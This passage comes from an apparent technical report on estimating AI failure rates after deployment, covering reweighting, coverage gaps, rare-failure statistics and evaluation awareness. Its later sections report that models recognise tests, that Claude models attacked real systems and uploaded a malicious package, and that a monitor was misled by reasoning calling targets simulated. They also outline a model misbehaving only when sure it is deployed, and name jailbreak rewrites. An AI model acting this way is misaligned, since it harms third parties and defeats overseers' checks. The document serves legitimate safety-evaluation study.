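| Plus the classifier's prediction of which dataset an example came from | 0.6 |

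Word overlap was the most obvious difference between the datasets, but weighting on it alone left an error of 16.9 points. The overlapping pairs formed a single class whose make-up had changed, as with the agentic tasks. Weighting with the classifier alone gave an error of 1.2 points, because it could identify the HANS examples perfectly. This worked only because the researchers had included some HANS examples in the evaluation.

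A developer without deployment labels would see the estimate change as they added slices, but not the right-hand column. If each new group of slices moves the estimate by several points, they have probably not found all the important differences. They may still have missed some when the estimate stops moving, because the remaining slices on their list may be irrelevant.

### Coarse weights for phones and maps

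Researchers in very different fields used coarse weights in 2026. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, work on agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A second model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the system carries out the action only if the score is below a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal risk control, so that harmful actions that go ahead stay within a chosen budget, such as 5% of all actions. To allow for a change in how people use their phones, they give each calibration action an importance weight based on the app on the screen, and clip the weights at a ceiling, w_max. If L_i is 1 when calibration action i is harmful and the threshold lets it through, the threshold must satisfy

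(Σ w_i L_i + w_max) / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ budget

The extra w_max in the numerator covers the case where the next action is harmful and has the largest possible weight. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration actions with an average weight of 1, and the budget is 5%. If weights are capped at 10, the threshold can let through harmful actions with a total weight of 40.5. If they are capped at 50, the total is only 2.5, so the system would have to block almost anything risky. A low cap keeps the agent useful, but it gives too little weight to apps that are much more common in deployment than in the calibration data.

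Feng, Du and colleagues don't claim that weighting fully restores the guarantee. In a banking app, for example, confirming a transfer is more dangerous than checking a balance, but weights by app can't correct for users who make more transfers. Clipping also can't help with an app missing from the calibration data, because there are no actions in that app to weight.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, study maps of air pollution. Their weights match only the *margins*, which are the overall shares for each feature taken separately. With five features of five classes each, this means matching 25 shares instead of one for each of the 3,125 combinations. Survey statisticians call this *raking*.

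Their main example is a map of nitrogen dioxide across Germany, based on 503 monitoring stations. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict, while most of the map is rural. Weighted estimates of the map's error were typically 15% to 35% lower than the other estimates. The true error over the whole country is unknown, but in simulations where the true error was known, weighting removed nearly all of the bias. Weighting also made the German estimate much less precise, because the effective sample size calculated from the weights was only 63.

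Most places on the map are far from any station, but most stations have a near neighbour, so ordinary cross-validation rarely tests predictions over long distances. Weighting alone can't add these difficult cases. Brenning and Suesse created them by holding out a station and also removing its neighbours within a varying distance. A developer of language models can add missing cases more directly, by writing or collecting prompts of that kind.

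Weighting the evaluation to match how often each feature occurs in deployment can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of the evaluation prompts are in English and need tools, and the other half are not in English and don't need tools. In deployment, the English prompts don't need tools and the non-English ones do. Half of the prompts are in English and half need tools in both settings, so every weight is 1 and the weighting leaves the error estimate unchanged, even though the evaluation contains none of the combinations found in deployment.

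### When a kind of prompt is missing

If the developer knows that a kind of prompt is missing, they can calculate how much uncertainty this causes. Suppose 5% of deployment prompts are in a language that the evaluation left out, and the other 95% have the same mix as before. The model could fail on none of the missing prompts or on all of them, so

lowest possible rate = 95% × 4.9% + 5% × 0% = 4.7%

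highest possible rate = 95% × 4.9% + 5% × 100% = 9.7%

The data are consistent with any rate from 4.7% to 9.7%. The width of this range equals the missing share, so labelling more prompts of the existing kinds would not narrow it. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 2.8% to 11.6%, based on the 95% interval for the corrected rate.

Standard estimators return a single value in this range, with no warning to the developer. The plain weighted estimate is 4.7%, because it counts the missing prompts as successes. The self-normalised estimate is 4.9%, because it applies the failure rate on the other prompts to the missing ones. An imputation model would give a different figure, depending on which labelled prompts it treats as most similar to the missing ones.

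Assumptions can narrow the range. If the developer is confident that the model fails on at most 40% of the missing prompts, twice the rate for the worst known kind, the upper limit falls to 6.7%. Grading some of the missing prompts is better. If the developer grades 100 of them, the missing kind adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the standard error of the overall rate, because it makes up only 5% of use. Grading 100 other prompts would probably reduce the uncertainty less.

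Even a small gap in coverage matters when failures are rare. If the failure rate on covered prompts is 10 in 100,000 and the evaluation omits 0.1% of use, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 110 in 100,000.

Whether deployment prompts are missing from the evaluation depends on how finely they are described. The original example sorted prompts into three kinds, and none was missing from the evaluation. If prompts are compared by their full text, nearly every deployment prompt is missing, and the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.

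### Why the data can't fill a gap

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that covariate shift alone does little to narrow that range. In a prompt version of their simplest construction, 2,000 prompts are numbered along a line so that similar prompts are next to each other. The evaluation contains the odd-numbered prompts, where the model always succeeds, and deployment contains the even-numbered ones, where it always fails.

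Covariate shift holds because no prompt appears in both sets, so none can have two different failure rates. The two sets also look almost the same, since any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of each. Yet the failure rate is 0% in the evaluation and 100% in use. If another model succeeded on all 2,000 prompts, the developer would see exactly the same labelled results and unlabelled prompts, so no method could estimate the failure rate correctly for both models.

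Overlap fails in this construction, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the construction doesn't depend on that failure. If each missing prompt had a tiny chance of appearing in the evaluation, overlap would formally hold, but a sample of ordinary size would still almost never include one.

The construction also shows that covariate shift can be a weak assumption for text. The assumption is easy to accept for full prompts, but it constrains almost nothing if no prompt occurs twice.

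Theorists have proved many limits on deployment error, often of the form

deployment error ≤ evaluation error + difference between the inputs + λ

These limits apply to a model that learns to predict labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single rule in the class under consideration could achieve in the two settings. In the example with odd and even prompts, the task is to predict which prompts fail, using rules that split the line at one point. The evaluation error is zero and the difference between the inputs is tiny, but λ is almost 1, because a rule that is right about the odd prompts is wrong about the even ones. Measuring λ requires labels from deployment. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) collects limits of this kind, and most of them contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data.

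A small λ isn't enough either if the inputs are too different. Suppose the evaluation is entirely in English and deployment is entirely in Finnish. "The model never fails" and "the model fails only in Finnish" both fit the evaluation perfectly. Whichever is true, one simple rule is right in both languages, so λ is zero, but the developer can't tell which rule it is. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift isn't enough when only one of the other two conditions, similar inputs or a small λ, also holds. They also show that reweighting can greatly improve a learned classifier on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the developer's data look the same for both.

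*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have read too much into these theorems, because a proof behind them relies on a problem that is hard to learn even without a shift. This is a fair objection to treating every shifted problem as hopeless, but it doesn't help with the odd and even prompts, where a few deployment labels would reveal the failures immediately. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, conclude that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that data can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are easy to collect.

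### What pseudo-labels assume about a gap

Nobody expects a real model to fail on every second prompt. Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming *smoothness*, which means that similar inputs have similar chances of failure. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, write this as

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ C × (distance between x and x′)^α

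where m(x) is the chance of the outcome for input x, and C and α describe how quickly it can change.

An imputation model needs an assumption of this kind to fill a gap. Suppose α = 1 and every prompt in the missing language is 0.2 away from an agentic prompt with a 6% chance of failure. If C is 0.5, the missing prompts have at most a 16% chance of failure, and the deployment error is between 4.7% and 5.5%. If C is 2, the deployment error could be as high as 7.0%. The narrower range comes entirely from the chosen value of C. Wang's penalty on steep curves has the same role in kernel ridge regression.

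Kpotufe and Martinet also measure how thinly the evaluation covers the neighbourhood of each deployment input, using a number they call the *transfer exponent*, γ. For a neighbourhood of radius r, as a fraction of the width of the whole space, the requirement is

P(neighbourhood) ≥ c × Q(neighbourhood) × r^γ

where c is a positive constant. If the importance weights have an upper limit, γ is zero and the evaluation labels are very useful. A larger γ means that evaluation inputs become scarce more quickly close to some deployment inputs. If a whole region is missing, γ is infinite, and evaluation labels do little to improve the best accuracy that a method can guarantee for deployment. Knowing both input distributions exactly wouldn't improve these rates, so a company can't close such a gap by collecting more unlabelled prompts from its logs.

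Like Wang's transfer sample size, the transfer exponent γ depends on the direction of the shift. If evaluation inputs fill a cube and deployment inputs lie on a flat slice through it, γ is 1 and the evaluation labels are still useful. If evaluation inputs lie only on the slice and deployment inputs fill the cube, γ is infinite. This is another argument for making an evaluation cover a broader range of inputs than deployment is expected to.

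A developer who uses importance weighting can see that some deployment prompts have no labelled counterpart, provided the weights are computed on a sensible description of the prompts. Pseudo-labelling makes this gap easy to miss, because the imputation model gives every prompt a prediction, and the predictions inside the gap look no different from the others.

Kaur cites published attacks that give good reason to doubt that language models are smooth in the relevant sense. These attacks rewrite a harmful request in the past tense, in another language, in code or as role play, and so obtain answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give. The rewritten request means nearly the same as the original, so an imputation model that judges prompts by their meaning would predict a refusal for both.

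A developer can test smoothness before relying on it, and Kaur recommends that evaluations report how consistent a model is across such rewrites. The developer could translate or reword 500 of the evaluation prompts, run the model on them and count how many verdicts change. If many change, the developer has little reason to trust the imputation model's predictions for a missing language or format. If few change, verdicts on those particular rewrites are probably safe to impute, but an attacker may find a rewrite that the developer didn't try.

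## Whether the same input gives the same outcome in use

An evaluation can cover every kind of deployment prompt and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose the model in the running example fails on 12% of agentic tasks in use, compared with 6% in the evaluation, while the rates for the other two kinds of prompt stay the same. The deployment error is then

50% × 1% + 40% × 12% + 10% × 20% = 7.3%

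Importance weighting still gives 4.9%, with the same 95% interval of 2.9% to 6.9%, because it uses only the evaluation results and the mix of prompts in use, and neither has changed. The interval excludes the true rate, and more data would make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong estimate. With a hundred times as many labelled prompts, it would run from about 4.7% to 5.1%.

An imputed average is wrong by the same amount, because the imputation model learns the 6% from the evaluation. The doubly robust estimator can't help either, since both of its parts rely on evaluation outcomes. Writing m_P(x) and m_Q(x) for the chance of failure on input x in the evaluation and in use, all three methods miss

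Σ Q(x) [m_Q(x) − m_P(x)]

which here is 40% × 6 points, or 2.4 percentage points.

Unlabelled data can't reveal the problem, as the earlier medical-test example showed. When Ulichney and Coston simulated outcomes that drifted further from those in the source data, every estimator they tried, including their own, became more biased.

### What counts as the input

Whether the outcome for an input has changed depends on what the developer records as the input. Suppose the 12% arises because customers give their agents a standing instruction to finish each task without asking for confirmation, and the model fails twice as often with this instruction, which is missing from the evaluation prompts.

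| Recorded input | Failure rate in the evaluation | Failure rate in use | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 6% | 12% | Covariate shift |
| The request and any standing instruction | 6% without the instruction, no data with it | 12% with the instruction | Overlap |

The model behaves identically in both rows. With the shorter description, the same input has two failure rates. The longer description gives each input a single failure rate, but then none of the deployment inputs appear in the evaluation.

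The longer description is more useful because it suggests a remedy. If the developer adds the instruction to half of the 150 agentic prompts and runs them again, about 9 of those 75 runs should fail. Each of the 75 runs gets a weight of 5.33, the agentic prompts without the instruction get zero, and the weighted estimate rises to 7.3%.

That remedy requires knowing about the cue. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, study the case where a cue u affects the outcome but nobody records it. Even if the chance of failure given both x and u is the same everywhere, the chance given x alone differs by

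m_Q(x) − m_P(x) = Σ [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)] m(x, u)

where the sum runs over the values of u. Their remedy is a *proxy*, a recorded variable that carries some information about the hidden one. For example, suppose agentic tasks fail 4% of the time when someone is watching the run and 14% when nobody is. The developer can't see who is watching, but 80% of unwatched runs happen at night, compared with 20% of watched ones. Two customers have supplied labelled results.

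| Setting | Unwatched runs (hidden) | Runs at night | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 20% | 32% | 6% |
| Customer B | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| New deployment | 80% | 68% | Unknown |

One customer has 18 points more night runs than the other and 3 points more failures. The new deployment has another 18 points of night runs, so the developer can correctly predict a failure rate of 12% without learning which runs were unwatched. Tsai and colleagues show that when the hidden variable has a limited number of values, this approach generally needs at least as many labelled sources as there are values. The night-time pattern must also be the same everywhere. If customer B works in another time zone, the prediction is useless.

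In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou instead let the outcomes and a few input features change, but assume that the remaining features have the same distribution as before, given those. Suppose half of failed agentic runs last over an hour, compared with 10% of successful ones. At a failure rate of 6%, 12.4% of runs would be that long. If 14.8% are that long in use, the assumption implies a failure rate of 12%. But customers who bring longer tasks would also produce more long runs, and the developer would then mistake harder work for worse behaviour, or the reverse. Both approaches replace covariate shift with another assumption that the developer can't check without labels.

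### Instructions, tools and earlier turns

Tests often leave out much of a language model's full input. In use, a coding agent's input includes the customer's standing instructions, a particular set of tools and perhaps hundreds of earlier steps. Most of Williams and colleagues' largest forecast errors came from the replay environment. They report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a test in which every tool works may miss it.

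Anthropic measured the effect of earlier turns while preparing *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In one incident, its Claude Mythos 5 model attacked real systems during a security exercise. The researchers replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
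|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder failed more often than not three turns after it was given, although a test that put it in the last message would suggest that it nearly always works. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it.

Adding a single option to the instructions can matter as much. In another incident, an internal research model had an impossible task because its target machine had shut down. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that the target was gone. A developer who tests agents with such an option but sells them without it is testing different inputs from the ones customers will use.

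### Users and attackers adapt

People change how they use a model once they have worked with it. Suppose 6% of an agent's software patches are faulty, and the customer's engineers initially catch 80% of the faulty ones. As they come to trust the agent, they check less carefully and catch only half. If a failure means a fault that reaches the finished product, the failure rate rises from 1.2% to 3%, although the prompts and patches are the same. Ulichney and Coston also mention feedback loops, in which a model's predictions influence people's decisions and therefore which outcomes are later recorded.

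Attackers deliberately vary their prompts to find ones that work. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of attack prompts in a test, someone who tries 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of finding one that succeeds. They can then reuse and share it, and soon most attack prompts may be copies of the few that succeed. In principle, weighting could correct for this change in the mix of inputs if the evaluation contained those prompts. But if a developer records them all as "attack prompts", the change will appear as a rise in that class's failure rate.

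Defences also change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how malicious use of Claude developed after the company's 2025 reports, and how the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A failure rate measured before release can therefore come to overstate the failure rate in use as well as understate it.

### Changed grading and selected labels

A change in grading rules can change the outcome even if every response stays the same. Suppose the evaluation counted an agentic run as a success if it finished the task, but under the rules used after release, a run also fails if it deleted a file without reporting it. If 6% of runs don't finish the task and another 6% finish it but make an unreported deletion, the failure rate rises from 6% to 12%. Williams and colleagues avoided this by finalizing their grading prompts before release.

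Keeping the same grader isn't always enough. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed it. The reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated, and the monitor's verdicts reflected that description. A grader that works well in tests could miss real failures if models' accounts of them are more convincing than those in the tests.

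Labels can also be misleading because of which results people choose to grade. In the earlier breakdown of the 150 agentic tasks, 3 of the 120 short tasks failed and 6 of the 30 long ones. If testers grade every long task but only 40 of the short ones, they will find about 1 failure among the short tasks, or 7 failures in 70, and the failure rate will look like 10% instead of 6%. The adjustment that Ulichney and Coston made for missing hospital tests also corrects for such *selective labels*:

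deployment error = E_P[w(x) × D/π(x) × L]

Here D is 1 if someone graded the result and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance that they grade a result for an input like x. Each graded short task has π = 1/3, so it counts three times. The rate before any importance weighting is therefore (6 + 3)/150, or 6%.

In Ulichney and Coston's intensive-care experiment, a method that corrected only for the change in patients overestimated the error at all three deployment hospitals, and the bias grew as the recording of outcomes depended more on the patients' features. They knew the true error because they had simulated the outcomes. With real laboratory results, they could compare the methods' estimates only with each other, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown.

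The correction doesn't work if a tester chooses which runs to label because they look suspicious for reasons nobody writes down. In the simulations, all the estimators became biased when an unrecorded variable affected both the labelling and the outcome.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is the cause that most worries AI safety researchers. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They also used AI monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how its overseers will judge it.

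| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

(Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't want, and reward hacking is getting a good score without doing the task properly.)

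GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every traditional test when asked, including private ones. It was no more likely to classify simulated deployments as tests than it was to classify real conversations that way. It classified 5% of real conversations as tests, and some of those classifications may be close to correct, because users do try out models informally.

Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose the model in the running example fails on 6% of agentic tasks when it takes them for a test and on 12% when it takes them for real use. If it recognises 99% of evaluation tasks and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, the gap between the two measured failure rates is

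(99% − 5%) × 6 points = 5.6 points

With the rates for simulated and real conversations, the gap would be about 0.02 points. This is a good argument for using production-like inputs, but it assumes that a model's behaviour depends on the same judgement it would output when prompted for one.

How awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour is much less clear than how often it occurs. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look less like tests and gave both versions to six models. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. If awareness caused these changes, the original tests made the models look worse than they would be in use.

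Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like real use and scored them with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. By the probe's threshold, the share of prompts that looked like real use rose only from 15% to 26%, so most of the rewritten prompts still looked like tests. The rewriting may also have changed the task. In the example they print, the original is a request to play a dishonest employee, while the new version is a request for advice on behalf of one. A model could reasonably play the employee but refuse to give the advice, regardless of whether either prompt looked like a test.

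How a model interprets a test may matter more than whether it recognises one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with safety-benchmark requests when its reasoning treated them as a test of instruction-following than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. A single awareness score would combine these two interpretations, which shift the failure rate in opposite directions.

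A developer also can't rely on a model to state that it suspects it is being evaluated. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never did so, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model acts on but doesn't state. Filtering the training data may not remove awareness either. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes removing examples of it from one stage of training, after which it rose again during a short training run.

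Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for unstated awareness of being evaluated. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence links awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse, so a reader can't tell how to adjust the results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised a related objection to an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Its main disagreement was that awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

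### A test has to be safe

Some researchers argue that better test inputs can never fully solve this problem. A developer who doesn't yet trust a model has to limit the harm it can do during a test, but a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. However realistic the test, a capable enough model might detect this difference. To misbehave without getting caught, a model wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and misbehave only when it was confident that it was deployed.

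In the terms of the hidden-cue example, this is a failure of overlap, because the full inputs on which such a model would misbehave occur only in deployment. A developer can add a missing instruction to an evaluation, but can't safely give the model real power to do harm there.

It is similarly difficult to measure before release whether a model can tell tests from deployment. A developer could build a realistic imitation of deployment and check whether the model distinguishes it from a test, but the imitation also has to be safe. If the model correctly treated both as tests, it would appear unable to tell tests from deployment.

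One way to put an upper limit on what a model could detect is to have human experts, with help from AI tools, try to distinguish test environments from stand-ins for deployment in which their actions have real effects. If they couldn't, a model of roughly human ability probably couldn't either. This would be expensive, and the comparison is imperfect because models may notice patterns in text that people miss. It also wouldn't apply to models well beyond human ability. And experts who did little better than chance on average might still find a few environments easy to identify, and a model could wait for those before behaving differently.

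The other reply, using production-like inputs, is fairly convincing for ordinary failures in chat. Replayed and real conversations produced similar evaluation awareness on all three of OpenAI's measures, and most chat replies give a model little power to do harm. The reply is less convincing for agents, because their tools are simulated in a replay. The safety argument still holds for them, but it concerns what a capable model with hidden aims could do and isn't evidence that any current model does it.

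A developer could also train a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, and adds that it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real.

### Mistaking real use for a test

Anthropic's September assessment shows why that advice matters. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Python's public package repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

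Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly interpreted the new evidence as coming from real systems.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the researchers edited the record to make this evidence clearer. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

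Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time, and extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Measuring only whether models believed they were in a simulation would have missed Opus 4.7's belief that the attack was authorised.

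Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. The failure rate in use therefore depends on how often a model would wrongly treat real systems as fake. If Mythos 5 treated something as fake in 90% of the test runs and would do so in 1% of similar real tasks, and if it never did serious harm otherwise, its failure rate in use would be about 0.9%. (The 90% and 1% are invented, and nobody has measured the second.) Anthropic also cautions that its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and that Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use.

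The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The 21% and 82% rates count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of simulation, but it does show that either rate would be a poor guide to the other setting.

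Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation was the cause. This matters for forecasting failures because an improvement from training should mostly carry over to real use, while one that depends on recognising a test may not.

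### Comparing matched classes after release

Once the model is in use, a developer can check whether each class of prompt still fails at the same rate. They draw a random sample of real responses, have people grade them by the same rules as the evaluation, sort the prompts into the same classes, and compare each class's failure rate with its rate in the evaluation. If the failure rate on agentic prompts in the running example has doubled, a sample of 1,000 responses might look like this, with the last two columns in percentage points.

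| Kind of prompt | Failures in the evaluation | Failures in the sample from use | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 8 of 800 (1%) | 5 of 500 (1%) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agentic tasks | 9 of 150 (6%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Conversations with distressed users | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 | 6.9 |

The increase for agentic tasks is probably real, though comparing three classes makes a chance difference more likely. The check is much weaker for distressed users, whose failure rate could have changed by 10 points without producing a clear result. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 50 evaluation prompts, so adding prompts would reduce it more than grading more conversations from use.

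The sample of graded runs must be random. If the developer graded only the agentic runs that users complained about, and users complained about half of the failures and 2% of the successes, 61% of the graded runs would be failures even if the true failure rate were still 6%.

A difference within a class can also mean that the mix of tasks in the class has changed, for example because customers bring longer tasks. The developer can check this by rerunning the 400 agentic prompts from use with the evaluation's instructions and tools. If about 12% still fail, the customers' tasks are harder than the testers', and finer classes could correct the estimate. If only about 6% fail, the prompts don't explain the difference, and the developer should look for what differs between the two sets of conditions and check whether the model can tell them apart.

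## What can be known about rare failures

A graded sample of 1,000 real responses can show that agentic tasks fail more often than expected, but it is almost useless for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses, because 99% of such samples wouldn't contain one. Each day, a service that gives 100 million responses would still produce about 1,000 of these failures.

All the methods described so far work poorly for failures this rare. An importance-weighted estimate adds up the weights of the observed failures, so if there are none, the estimate and its usual standard error are both zero. If there is only one, the estimate depends entirely on that failure's weight. Even very large samples can miss rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Even assuming that the search would catch any new kind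 that appeared at least ten times, they could only rule out those more common than about 2.9 in 100,000.

### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, a model that never fails in n trials probably has a failure rate below 3/n. If a model never fails on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%. To get the limit down to 1 in 100,000, a developer needs 300,000 trials without a failure. The limit also depends on correct grading. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

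Test prompts are often less independent than they look, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. Suppose the prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. By the standard correction that Kaur gives, 520 prompts are then about as informative as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. (Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough approximation.)

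Kaur also calculated how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model fails either at rate p or at half that rate. A clean test is less likely under the higher rate, by a factor of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table shows how many prompts without a failure it takes to shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of two or ten. The last column gives the chance that a model with the higher rate has no failures in a 520-prompt test.

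| Higher failure rate | Prompts for a factor of 2 | Prompts for a factor of 10 | Chance of a clean 520-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

Existing benchmarks are large enough to provide useful evidence about failures as common as 1%, and Kaur rightly objects to dismissing them as worthless. But each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many prompts. With 100,000 prompts, we cannot shift the odds between two failure rates by even a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A factor of two is a small update, enough only to turn even odds into two to one.

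The exact numbers depend on the comparison. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 69 prompts would be enough in the first row instead of 138, but the tenfold scaling would stay the same.

A skilled attacker can supply stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the higher failure rate is 0.1%. The developer would have to measure those success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, and it tests whether an attacker can make the model fail, not how often the model will fail in use.

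### Oversampling dangerous inputs on purpose

Importance weighting is most useful for rare failures when the developer designs the test for it. The developer includes a much higher proportion of dangerous prompts than users send, then uses the weights to correct for the difference. Because the developer chose the sampling rates, the density ratio doesn't have to be estimated from the prompts' features.

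Suppose one class of prompt makes up 0.1% of traffic and the model fails on 1% of the prompts in that class. The developer draws 100,000 prompts from its logs, including 10,000 from this class.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Prompts tested | Weight | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous class | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 90,000 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 observed |

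After weighting, the 100 failures give an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that. An ordinary random sample would need about 10 million prompts for the same precision. The developer does need to know that the class makes up 0.1% of use, but sorting a million logged prompts would measure that share with a relative error of about 3%, without grading any responses.

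The estimate is weakest for the other 99.9% of traffic, where 90,000 tests found no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be about 3 in 100,000, which is more than the estimated overall rate. The true overall rate could therefore be between about 1 and 4 in 100,000. The usual error bar of 0.1 in 100,000 omits this uncertainty because it reflects only the failures that the test found.

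Changing the split between the two groups hardly helps. If the developer tested only 1,000 dangerous prompts and moved the other 9,000 tests to the rest, the limit for the rest would fall only from 3.3 to 3.0 in 100,000, while the standard error for the dangerous class would triple. Lowering that limit to 0.1 in 100,000 would take 3 million tests without a failure. Looking for other dangerous classes within the rest and oversampling those too would take fewer tests, but the developer has to think of those classes first.

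Williams and colleagues propose adding this kind of sampling to OpenAI's deployment simulation, by skewing the sample towards conversations where misalignment is more likely and then correcting for the bias. Without it, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They haven't yet tested the method, and they point out that it wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a new ability or tool that old conversations don't require. When failures are this rare, false alarms would greatly outnumber real failures, so people would have to check every response the grader flags.

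*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises another concern, that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The concern is minor if the failure is an offensive sentence that only a grader reads, but serious for an agent whose test environment might turn out to be connected to the internet.

### Cars, drones and word problems

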